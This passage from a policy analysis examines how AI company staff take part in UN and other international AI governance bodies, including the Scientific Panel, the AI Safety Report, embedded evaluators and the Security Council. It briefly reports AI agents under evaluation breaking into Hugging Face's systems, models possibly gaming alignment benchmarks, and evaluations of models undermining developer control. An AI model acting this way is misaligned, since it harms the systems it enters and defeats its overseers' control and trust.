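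Tucker and colleagues also found no stated method for handling disagreement. The Panel's mandate is to set out where scientists agree and where they do not, but the report refers to a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. This makes the role of company scientists harder to judge, because readers cannot tell whether Nickel or Barral objected to a passage about frontier developers, or whether the Panel softened a sentence to keep every member's support. The critics asked for meeting summaries, records of minority views and an explanation of how the Panel chooses its priorities.

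It may have been too much to expect the Panel to produce a full set of procedures in three months. Its members first met in March, and by the end of June they had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Panel called its report preliminary and promised wider consultation. But lack of time does not explain the missing declarations, since candidates had to file them before they were appointed.

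By Oweke's account, the procedures were missing partly because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to work out the rules while running the Panel. Oweke thought their choices before the first full annual report would determine whether the Panel gains authority.

The critics also proposed a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates. The Panel already has a partial firewall. Three editors from the United Nations University help draft its reports and answer to the Panel on content, although the university manages them administratively.

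### What has happened since

The Panel does not appear to have publicly answered the July criticism or published rules of procedure. The UN's general explanation is that members' service in a personal capacity, together with compulsory disclosure, helps keep the advice impartial. A press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) went further and described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". That description is hard to reconcile with the membership of a research director at Meta, and is true only in the sense that Meta is not allowed to tell him what to write.

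On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The Panel announced the findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

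Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation into links between the Panel and donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company has anyone on the Panel, so a count of employees would miss these ties.

In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the brief itself in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They still objected to the Panel's opacity, and argued that it had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. That argument seems only partly fair, because the Panel did say that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. If the framing did favour OpenAI, it was not because an OpenAI employee had helped to write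 the brief.

### The duties of a UN expert

The Panel's report includes one further safeguard. Members have the status of "experts on mission", a UN term for people who carry out a task for the organisation without joining its staff. They come under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), and each signs a declaration promising not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside source. For a company scientist, this gives some legal meaning to serving in a personal capacity, because she would break her promise if she obeyed a manager who told her to oppose a paragraph.

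The regulations also contain a duty to recuse, which the resolution lacks. If an expert helps manage a business or has a financial interest in one, and she or the business could benefit from her UN position, she must sell the interest or formally withdraw from the matter. Tucker and colleagues did not mention this rule when they called for recusal, and it slightly weakens their case. But it is a general rule for all UN experts, and much of how it applies to company employees is unclear. An employee with shares in her company clearly has a financial interest, but a salary alone may not count as one, and leading a research team may not count as management.

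The Secretary-General decides whether a conflict exists, in consultation with whoever appointed the expert. For the Panel, that is the General Assembly, which has 193 member states. This procedure seems unlikely to settle a dispute over one paragraph before the next drafting meeting.

He can also ask experts for a financial disclosure statement, but the UN must keep it confidential. This may help explain why readers have seen no individual declarations. However, the resolution's disclosure duty is separate and does not require secrecy. The Panel could ask its members to publish what they have declared.

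The regulations bar experts from accepting outside payment for work they do as part of their UN duties, which could cause trouble for anyone on a company salary. According to the UN's official commentary, most experts work part-time and have other jobs, so ordinary employment is allowed. But a company that gives its scientist paid leave to attend Panel meetings comes close to paying her for UN work, and the regulations do not settle whether this is allowed.

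### An unreleased model

Suppose a member of the Panel works for a frontier AI company that is testing a new model. The Panel's draft report states that AI gives untrained people little help in making a dangerous virus, which is a fair summary of the published research. But her company's internal tests suggest that the new model gives a lot of help, and the company plans to release it in three months, after adding safeguards.

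She could tell her colleagues about the tests, but she has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement. UN experts have some legal immunity for their official acts, and only the Secretary-General can decide whether it applies. But the regulations state that immunity is no excuse for breaking private obligations, and they separately require experts to honour those obligations. So although her company is not allowed to instruct her, it can rely on the agreement she signed when she took the job. The effect on the report is much the same as if the company had told her not to mention the tests.

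She could let the sentence stand without comment, but then her name would appear on a report she knows is about to mislead governments, and the regulations also require her to be truthful in her work. The disclaimer that nobody has to endorse every point protects her reputation but does not help the reader. Even if the Panel published minority views, as its critics want, she could record that she disagreed but not why.

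Most people in her position would probably try to change the wording without giving the real reason. She might propose adding that the finding applies only to released models and could soon be out of date. The public evidence alone justifies that caveat, so her colleagues could accept it. If she insisted on anything stronger, they would have to take her word for it, and they couldn't distinguish her from a scientist who pressed for a more reassuring sentence because it suited her employer. She might also reveal the secret by insisting too hard.

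Withdrawing from the discussion would deal with her conflict of interest but leave the error in place, because the only member who knew about it would be out of the room. Her declaration would not alert the others either, since it would accurately list her employer and perhaps her shares, which they already know about. The test result makes her general conflict acute, and she cannot declare that result without revealing it.

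She could also go back to her company and argue for publication. This may be the most useful thing she can do, and a respected scientist might succeed. But the company would then decide what the Panel learns, and when. If it refused, it would still control her pay, her promotion and her next project, and it has made no promise to the UN. Oweke noted that some of the companies with staff on the Panel have been accused of suppressing their own researchers' unfavourable work. A scientist who has seen this happen to a colleague may keep quiet without being told to.

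The secrecy rules also cover information she gets from the Panel. If the Panel decides to write a brief about her company's model, or a rival's, she may not pass on what she learns from the drafts or use it for her employer's benefit, even after she leaves the Panel. But her company might gain a lot from a few weeks' warning, and a casual remark would leave no trace. If the UN found out while she was still a member, it could end her appointment. According to the official commentary, the duty might be difficult to enforce once her term was over, but the UN could at least put a note in her file so that it would not engage her again.

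## Reviewers, expert rosters and staff on loan

A company employee can also help an international body without joining it. She can comment on a draft, answer a narrow technical question, or work in the secretariat for a few months while her employer keeps her job open. None of these roles carries a vote, so they give her company less chance to steer the conclusions than a panel seat would. The company can still have some influence, because somebody has to decide which comments to accept, and because companies supply much of the evidence, whoever writes the report.

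### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest example of companies acting as reviewers is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in the UK. It is separate from the UN's Scientific Panel, although Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the Panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026.

Just over 30 people wrote it, mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks. None lists a frontier AI company as an employer. The writer with the closest tie to one is probably Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models and has worked with OpenAI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated a separate panel of advisers, who gave "technical feedback only". The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

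Companies take part at the review stage. The acknowledgements list 18 reviewers from industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and 30 from civil society. xAI and the Chinese AI companies are not listed. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, so the two categories overlap a little. Company reviewers represent their organisations, so a company can clear its comments with its lawyers first and can choose to disclose an unpublished result.

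Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then produce a consolidated draft for the state-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, and the reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". Neither governments nor companies vote on the text. The writing team has full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

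Companies don't make the final judgement in this process, but outsiders can't easily check how much the companies' comments mattered. The report names the companies but not the employees who reviewed the draft, and it doesn't include their comments. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If Bengio's team did the same, readers could see whether OpenAI had asked for a milder sentence about its models and whether the writers had agreed. Companies might then be more guarded, especially in comments that hint at unpublished work, but the writers could keep those few comments confidential and publish the rest.

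The report also thanks about 70 informal reviewers by name but does not list their employers. One reviewer is James Manyika, the Google executive who co-chaired the UN's Advisory Body. A reader who did not recognise his name could take him for an independent expert.

### Informal advice and rosters

The UN's Panel has a much looser arrangement. The UN General Assembly's resolution allows it to "consult informally with external experts" but gives no further detail. It does not require the Panel to list the people it consults, record their advice or answer it. Candidates for the Panel had to commit to "meeting, drafting and reviewing", so the members themselves seem to be the main reviewers.

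An expert roster would formalize such consultations. The UN climate convention has used one for many years. Governments nominate experts, and the secretariat picks a team from the list to check a country's greenhouse gas inventory, excluding experts from that country. An AI body could keep a similar roster of vetted company engineers, publish it, and record who answered which question. It could then ask an engineer from one company whether a rival's hacking test was hard enough, without showing her the rest of the draft.

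Whoever picks an expert from a roster can often predict the answer that expert will give, so the selection matters as much as the vetting. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. An engineer who changed jobs a year ago may no longer know how her former colleagues test their models.

### The Oxford design

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's design in detail. The design would give companies several ways to contribute while keeping them out of the group that writes the main report.

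A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write that report each year. Nobody could join while working for a company or a government, or while earning large consulting fees from one, but former employees could. Four working groups of 15 to 20 people each would supply the material. Up to three members of each group could have ties to industry or civil society, so companies could fill at most 12 of the 60 to 80 places, or 15 to 20 per cent. The groups would work by consensus, so a single company employee could in theory delay a chapter. A norm of including every credible position would make this less likely, because the employee could get her view into the text without blocking anyone else's.

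Companies would also have an industry advisory council, with members from large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI. It would meet at least three times a year and comment on the draft. Morse and colleagues thought companies might share more of what they know if the meetings were regular. That is plausible for general know-how, but regular meetings would not remove a company's commercial reasons for keeping a test result secret.

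The council could add a footnote to the report only if all its members agreed, while any state on the governing council could add a dissent on its own. This rule would probably produce footnotes about what the whole industry dislikes. A company with good evidence against a finding would first have to persuade its competitors.

The 40 states on the governing council would have the final say and could change a sentence by a two-thirds majority. A company that failed to persuade the scientists could still lobby governments, but it would need 27 of them to vote for the change.

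| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | Oxford design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the main report? | A writing team under a chair | The 40 members | A committee of 15–20 experts |
| Do company employees write? | None in the 2026 edition | Yes | Only in the working groups |
| How do other company staff comment? | On a consolidated draft | Informally, if the Panel asks | Through an industry council |
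| Who has the last word? | The writing team and its chair | The Panel | 40 member states |

### Where the evidence comes from

An international AI body can exclude all company employees and still depend on companies for its evidence. For claims about what AI can do, the provenance (the record of who produced a finding, how, and with whose money) often leads back to the company that sells the model.

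In Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues wrote that the UN Panel's preliminary report relied on developers and groups close to them, for example for scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and for forecasts of how quickly AI agents will become able to complete longer tasks. They objected mainly that the Panel had not explained how it corrected for the source of this evidence.

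However, evidence described as "close to developers" varies widely in its independence. The best-known estimates of how fast these tasks are growing come from METR, a nonprofit that designs and runs its own tests. METR often needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but its results are still much more independent than the figures in a company's launch announcement. Readers of the Panel's report would want to know which kind of evidence supports each claim.

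Even the *International AI Safety Report*, which has no company writers, relies on companies for some of its evidence. Its evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks includes security analyses by AI companies. Bengio and colleagues helpfully attribute this evidence openly, but companies choose which of their analyses to publish. A report could therefore be accurate in every sentence and still be too reassuring or too alarming overall because of what companies left out.

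Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish its method for assessing evidence, disclose the evidence that others submit, and use consistent language about how confident it is. In practice, the Panel could attach a short note to each important claim about capabilities, stating who built the test, who ran it, who paid for it, and whether anyone outside the company had repeated it. The Panel could then express less confidence in results that only the developer has seen. This would require no new powers and little money.

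Getting outsiders to repeat the tests is harder. The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research and it has no laboratory, so national AI institutes or universities would have to run them. Repeating a test also doesn't always help. Cotra (2026) observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. If it has, an outsider who ran the same benchmark on the same model would get the same inflated score. To detect this, the outsider would need to know how the company trained the model, which normally only the company knows.

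### Company staff on loan

An international body can get such knowledge through a secondment, in which a company lends the body an employee who has it. She follows the body's instructions while she is there, and the company often continues to pay her.

The UN calls people who work for it at someone else's expense "gratis personnel". In the mid-1990s governments lent it more than a hundred military officers to help run peacekeeping operations. Most came from richer countries, which could afford to lend staff, and developing countries objected. In 1997 the General Assembly decided that the UN could accept such loans only exceptionally and temporarily, either for very specialised work that needs expertise the UN lacks or for urgent help with a new or expanded task. Separate rules cover schemes in which governments sponsor junior officers. People on loan also promise not to take instructions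 from outside the UN.

An engineer who designs tests for dangerous capabilities could plausibly meet the condition about specialised work. But the objection that led to the 1997 rules would apply even more strongly here. Only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, employ such engineers, and a small firm in Nairobi could not afford to lend anyone.

It therefore matters who pays a borrowed employee's salary. If the company pays, it can choose whom to send and when to call them back. If the body pays, it probably can't match the company's salary. One possible compromise is based on Tucker and colleagues' advice on the Panel's funding. They wanted donors to pay into a common pool, or at least into protected funds, so that no government's money would be tied to a particular piece of work. Companies could pay into a similar pool, which the body could use to borrow the people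 it wanted, including from companies that had not contributed.

The body would also have to decide how much an engineer on loan may see of what her employer's rivals submit. AI companies have a similar worry about outside evaluators who work in their offices. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. An international body could reasonably be just as strict, for example by keeping a Google DeepMind engineer away from OpenAI's submissions and having her work only on general test methods.

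The risks continue after she returns to her company. The body can forbid her to pass on what she read, and can ask her company to keep her out of its dealings with the body for a year or so, but she will still know which weaknesses the drafters had noticed in a rival's model. Knowing that she would return may also have influenced the papers she wrote for the body.

Perhaps for these reasons, proposals to lend company engineers to an international AI body are very rare. The Advisory Body's plan for a UN AI office relied on staff from UN agencies, and the General Assembly asked for secretariat support for the Panel from across the UN system, including an existing group of UN agencies that work on AI. Morse and colleagues suggested that a government institute, the UK's AI institute, serve as vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks because it had experience organising the Safety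 Report.

The Safety Report already works roughly this way. Nine members of its secretariat come from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. This arrangement brings in technical staff who don't work for companies, but it also ties the report more closely to one government.

The General Assembly's resolution may still allow companies to lend staff, because it does not limit private contributions to money. A company could offer six months of an engineer's time, provided the offer was public. The UN would then presumably have to apply its rules on gratis personnel.

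### Evaluators who work inside companies

In the autumn of 2026, loans began in the opposite direction, with outside evaluators going to work inside AI companies. They work for private organisations and do not represent any international body, but their agreements are the best available evidence of what a company will show outsiders and let them publish.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. It also wanted evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially.

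Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain information.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used this right to publish a table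 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that depends heavily on judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Cotra had warned about this situation in September, arguing that the science of losing control of AI was too immature to base safety standards on opaque judgements, and that the evidence itself should be public.

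This limitation would matter more to a scientific panel than to most readers. The panel could cite METR's conclusion but could not check the reasoning or compare it with other evidence. The table of withheld evidence may be more useful to the panel than it looks, because members could use it to make fairly precise requests to Anthropic.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar but narrower agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

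*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, describes six weeks of work from early December on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. It pays for computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

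Transluce controls the text of its report, but it cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The word "request" suggests that Transluce could refuse, but Transluce expects that redactions may limit the evidence it can share. If the two disagree, they can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

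*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo Research who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and the limits of what it could examine.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. But he argued that the pilots fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He thought they plausibly met a weaker commitment, the White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Transluce's description of its access supports his assessment.

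#### What the agreements mean for an international body

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet in private negotiations with evaluators, both companies sought considerable control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Publication does pose a real problem for companies, because the details that reveal how dangerous a model is can also reveal how to build it. But without a law or an agreed standard, the company decides what can be published, and it also chooses its evaluators.

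Evaluators disagree about what they should do inside a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims, much as auditors do in other industries. Cotra doubted that companies make claims precise enough for this and thought talk of auditing was premature. An international body could help settle the matter by specifying which claims it wants from every developer. It could then compare the answers, even if each evaluator had to leave out part of the evidence.

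The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is probably the most serious obstacle. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's internal models was unusually deceptive, neither the public nor the UN's Panel would learn anything about that model from Transluce's report. The complete findings would go to the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An international body could ask companies to share the unredacted version with a few of the body's vetted staff. Those staff would have to keep the details secret, but they could tell their colleagues that a reassuring sentence in the draft was wrong.

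## Observers, accredited participants and invited speakers

Company reviewers and staff on loan work mostly out of public view, but a company can also send someone to speak for it openly at a meeting where only states make decisions. People often call such a company an "observer", a term that covers three arrangements, each giving the company different rights.

### Three meanings of "observer"

Standing observer status carries over from one meeting to the next, while accreditation covers a single meeting or process. An invitation to brief goes to a named person, who speaks and then has no further part in the work.

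None of the UN's new AI bodies gives companies standing observer status, and the General Assembly's resolution on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue does not provide for it. The Dialogue admits observers, but CADE's notice for the first session, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, uses the word for those who already hold that status at the UN. It lists companies separately, among the groups that need accreditation.

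Since 1994, the General Assembly has reserved observer status for states and intergovernmental organisations, with a few exceptions, including one in 2016 for the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses around the world. Business as a whole therefore has a standing place at the UN, but no individual AI company does. An accredited company must reapply each year, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide to the process, warns organisations not to assume that attending one session guarantees a place at the next.

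Companies have a more permanent position in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). But it dates from 1865, and companies join it largely to work on technical standards.

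The AI for Good Global Commission includes executives as full members rather than observers. Brookings counts about 44 members, including James Manyika, who previously co-chaired the Advisory Body. The Commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it is not an obvious place to debate rules for frontier models.

### How the Global Dialogue works

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and excludes military AI. Under the resolution, each session has a plenary for governments and all other groups, with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's report, and thematic discussions. For each session, the president of the General Assembly appoints one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The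 resolution does not require anyone to approve the summary.

The second Dialogue, in May 2027, adds a step that is closed to companies. Its co-chairs will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. They must take into account the earlier summaries and other groups' contributions. The result will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact.

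The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* allowed companies to "follow the discussion" while ministers spoke in the governmental segment, and to speak in the thematic discussions if they had signed up in advance. In the advance programme that the nonprofit Internet Society published, governments had three and a half hours to themselves over the two days. Each of the four themes had three hours, which companies shared with governments and everyone else.

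### Who got into the Geneva session

To register for the first session, a company had to upload a passport or identity card for each person and a nomination letter on its letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department. The organisers reviewed every request. The United Nations did not list a declaration of interests among the required documents, though such a declaration matters less for someone who openly represents a company.

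Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* describes a closed meeting for delegates whom the organisers had reviewed beforehand. The meeting was not very exclusive, though. In the United Nations transcript *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Estonian co-chair Rein Tammsaar mentioned more than 4,000 participants and 1,800 entities. Other counts are lower but still in the thousands, and the UN streamed the main sessions online.

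The rule against attending in a purely personal capacity did not apply to members of the Scientific Panel, who attended in that capacity. The programme listed Joëlle Barral among the members presenting the Panel's report but omitted her employer, Google DeepMind. In the same week, the ITU advertised her under her DeepMind title as a speaker at its own AI summit.

The labels were inconsistent even within the Dialogue's programme. It listed Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who works for Microsoft, only as a Panel member, and Jian Wang, who is also on the Panel, only as the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Anyone who relied on the programme would have taken Tadesse for an independent expert and Wang for a company representative. The organisers could avoid this by printing both affiliations and stating in what capacity each person is speaking.

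### Leading a session

Some outside organisations had roles beyond speaking. Digital Watch reported in *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* that the co-chairs wanted each theme to have two leaders, one from a member state and one from another group. The co-chairs received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to their letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026).

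The four leaders from outside government were:

- Rashid Khan, co-founder of Yellow.ai, which sells chatbots to businesses, on opportunities;
- Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, on the divide between countries;
- Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, on safety;
- Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub Africa on human rights.

This role probably offers more influence than giving a speech. The leaders opened their sessions and helped to settle the programmes and identify points the co-chairs might include in their summary. Khan's selection shows that a company can hold the role, but no frontier AI company did. It is unclear from the letter whether any had applied.

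The Partnership on AI had the closest ties to the frontier companies, since Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and IBM founded it in 2016. But according to the United Nations' transcript of the safety session, *Thematic discussion 3*, Finlay called for stronger disclosure from private companies and for outside evaluators to verify what they disclose. She added that a safety standard "set by a few" is neither accountable nor safe.

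### What companies contributed

Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. The ITU's account does not give a separate ranking for companies. It describes a consensus that the process should continue after July, based on more than 500 submissions that asked for this. That is about a third of the total, although many of the others may not have raised the question.

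CCIA (2026), a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, asked for industry to take part on an equal footing with governments and complained that gaps in governance make it harder to develop and deploy AI across borders. The General Assembly's design rules out an equal footing, because governments alone will agree the common understandings, but companies came fairly close to it in the thematic discussions.

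Frontier companies were not prominent in Geneva. The advance programme listed Yossi Matias, a vice-president of Google, on a panel about opportunities, and Wang on the next panel. Two business associations, the US Council for International Business and the International Chamber of Commerce, also had speakers. The programme listed no one from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it had no names for the second day, when the safety session took place. Staff from either company could also have attended without being on a panel.

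Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT services firm, was the company speaker on the first safety panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the Scientific Panel's critics, moderated and held each speaker to three minutes. Ahmed spoke about the cost of complying with different rules in every market. Infosys had tried and failed to build an AI model that would match one set of rules to another. He said that "transparency" in a standard from the International Organization for Standardization means roughly that a model can be explained, while in the EU's AI Act it means that a company keeps logs and can supply evidence. He wanted a detailed map of the individual requirements.

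Few governments have this useful knowledge, and nobody needed a vote to supply it. Sharing it also served Infosys, which would save money if rules matched, and Ahmed was open about that.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who led the session with Finlay, argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more say over which risks people measure and which benchmarks they accept. If she is right, a frontier company can shape the discussion in Geneva without sending anyone.

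The UN also used the session to make public demands of companies. In United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the transcript of the opening plenary, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge. Companies would accept independent oversight and test any system that children can access. They would also prevent, detect and remove sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human. Guterres repeated a call for every major AI company to publish its systems' carbon emissions and use of water and land. He noted that a few companies had taken first steps.

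Neither request is binding. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, gave reporters an example of a company responding to the threat of losing market access. She said xAI very quickly disabled a feature of its Grok chatbot that could undress women and girls in photographs, once countries such as India made clear that the app could not operate in their markets otherwise.

### How the summary used the contributions

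Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, said in July that the summary would draw on the written submissions and on what people said in the sessions. The published version has four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity.
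2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

It is hard to trace any of this to a company. The fourth area includes a call for "interoperable approaches", meaning rules that work together across borders, which Infosys wanted. But the General Assembly had already put interoperability on the agenda in 2025, and it was in the title of the safety session before Ahmed spoke.

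The four areas are closer to governments' requests than to those of most other groups. The first two both involve capacity-building. Safety has no area of its own and comes up most directly in the sentence about children. This is only weak evidence that the co-chairs favoured governments, because nearly everyone has to accept an area of agreement, and states probably disagree more about safety rules than about help for poorer countries.

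The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, campaigners, academics and investors, helped to organise a meeting of 180 people in Geneva the day after the Dialogue. GNI's report of the meeting, *Governing AI Together* (2026), records that participants complained about the same uncertainty, objecting that they could not see how outside contributions shape the outcome. López and Tammsaar attended part of the meeting, so they heard at least some of this directly. GNI's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records a repeated request for more openness about how the organisers set the agenda.

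Campaign groups also asked the organisers to confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead, help people from poorer countries get visas, and find a way for those who cannot take the floor to contribute, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. These problems affect frontier companies much less. A company with a policy team in Europe can send someone to Geneva at a few days' notice, so it has an advantage even when the rules look the same for everyone.

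Brookings reported that unnamed experts at a private discussion later in July were cautiously positive. Some thought that governments of poorer countries had their first real chance to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and pointed out that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

### Three chief executives at the Security Council

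The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed a much more powerful UN body, the Security Council, on 23 September 2026, at a meeting France had convened to discuss AI. The four briefers were, in order, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and, by video link, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had given this order the day before.

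The UN Security Council can hear from guests without accrediting them. Rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure allows it to invite "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information or other help. In practice, the state presiding over the Council usually proposes the speakers. If another member objects, the Council can vote on the invitation, which then needs nine of the 15 votes. No member can veto it, because the question is procedural.

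The choice of speakers depends heavily on who organises the meeting. An Anthropic co-founder briefed the UN Security Council in 2023, and Meta's chief AI scientist did so in 2024. The briefers announced for South Korea's 2025 debate were Guterres and two academics, Bengio and Yejin Choi, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). France, by contrast, had already invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with G7 leaders in June.

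Delangue's presence made the 2026 meeting unusual. OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems two months earlier, and the Scientific Panel had published its brief on the incident two days before the meeting. The Council could therefore hear from both companies involved and from the Panel's co-chair.

#### What the speakers asked for

Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, whether people estimate it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping humans in control, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also asked for fast reporting of incidents and for secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. OpenAI had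 published a written proposal on standards the day before.

Amodei warned that AI could become a risk to "humanity as a whole" if people manage it badly, and said Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing such risks. He and OpenAI's CEO both promised to slow down if safety required it, and argued that companies should not settle these questions alone. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that each company had released new models in the week since they called for the industry to pace itself.

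Bengio asked for a system of licences for frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Altman largely agreed with him about the dangers and said that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Under a licensing system, a public authority would decide whether that case was strong enough, rather than the company itself.

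#### The American position

The day before the meeting, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The executives were asking the Council for international rules that it could not impose without their own government's consent, because the United States can veto any Council resolution.

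The requests may have carried little risk for the companies, since a chief executive can safely support rules that he expects a government to block. But the speeches also put Altman and Amodei publicly at odds with a president whose administration can do their companies considerable harm. The evidence does not show which consideration mattered more to them.

### Does speaking bring influence?

A speaker without a vote can influence some documents much more easily than others.

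| Document | Who decides what it contains? | How could a company's idea get in? |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a Security Council meeting | UN staff, who transcribe the speeches | The company's representative says it |
| Co-chairs' summary of a Dialogue | Two ambassadors | They choose to include it |
| Common understandings, due in 2027 | Governments | The co-chairs or a government take it up |
| Security Council resolution | The Council's 15 members | A member proposes it and none of the five permanent members vetoes it |

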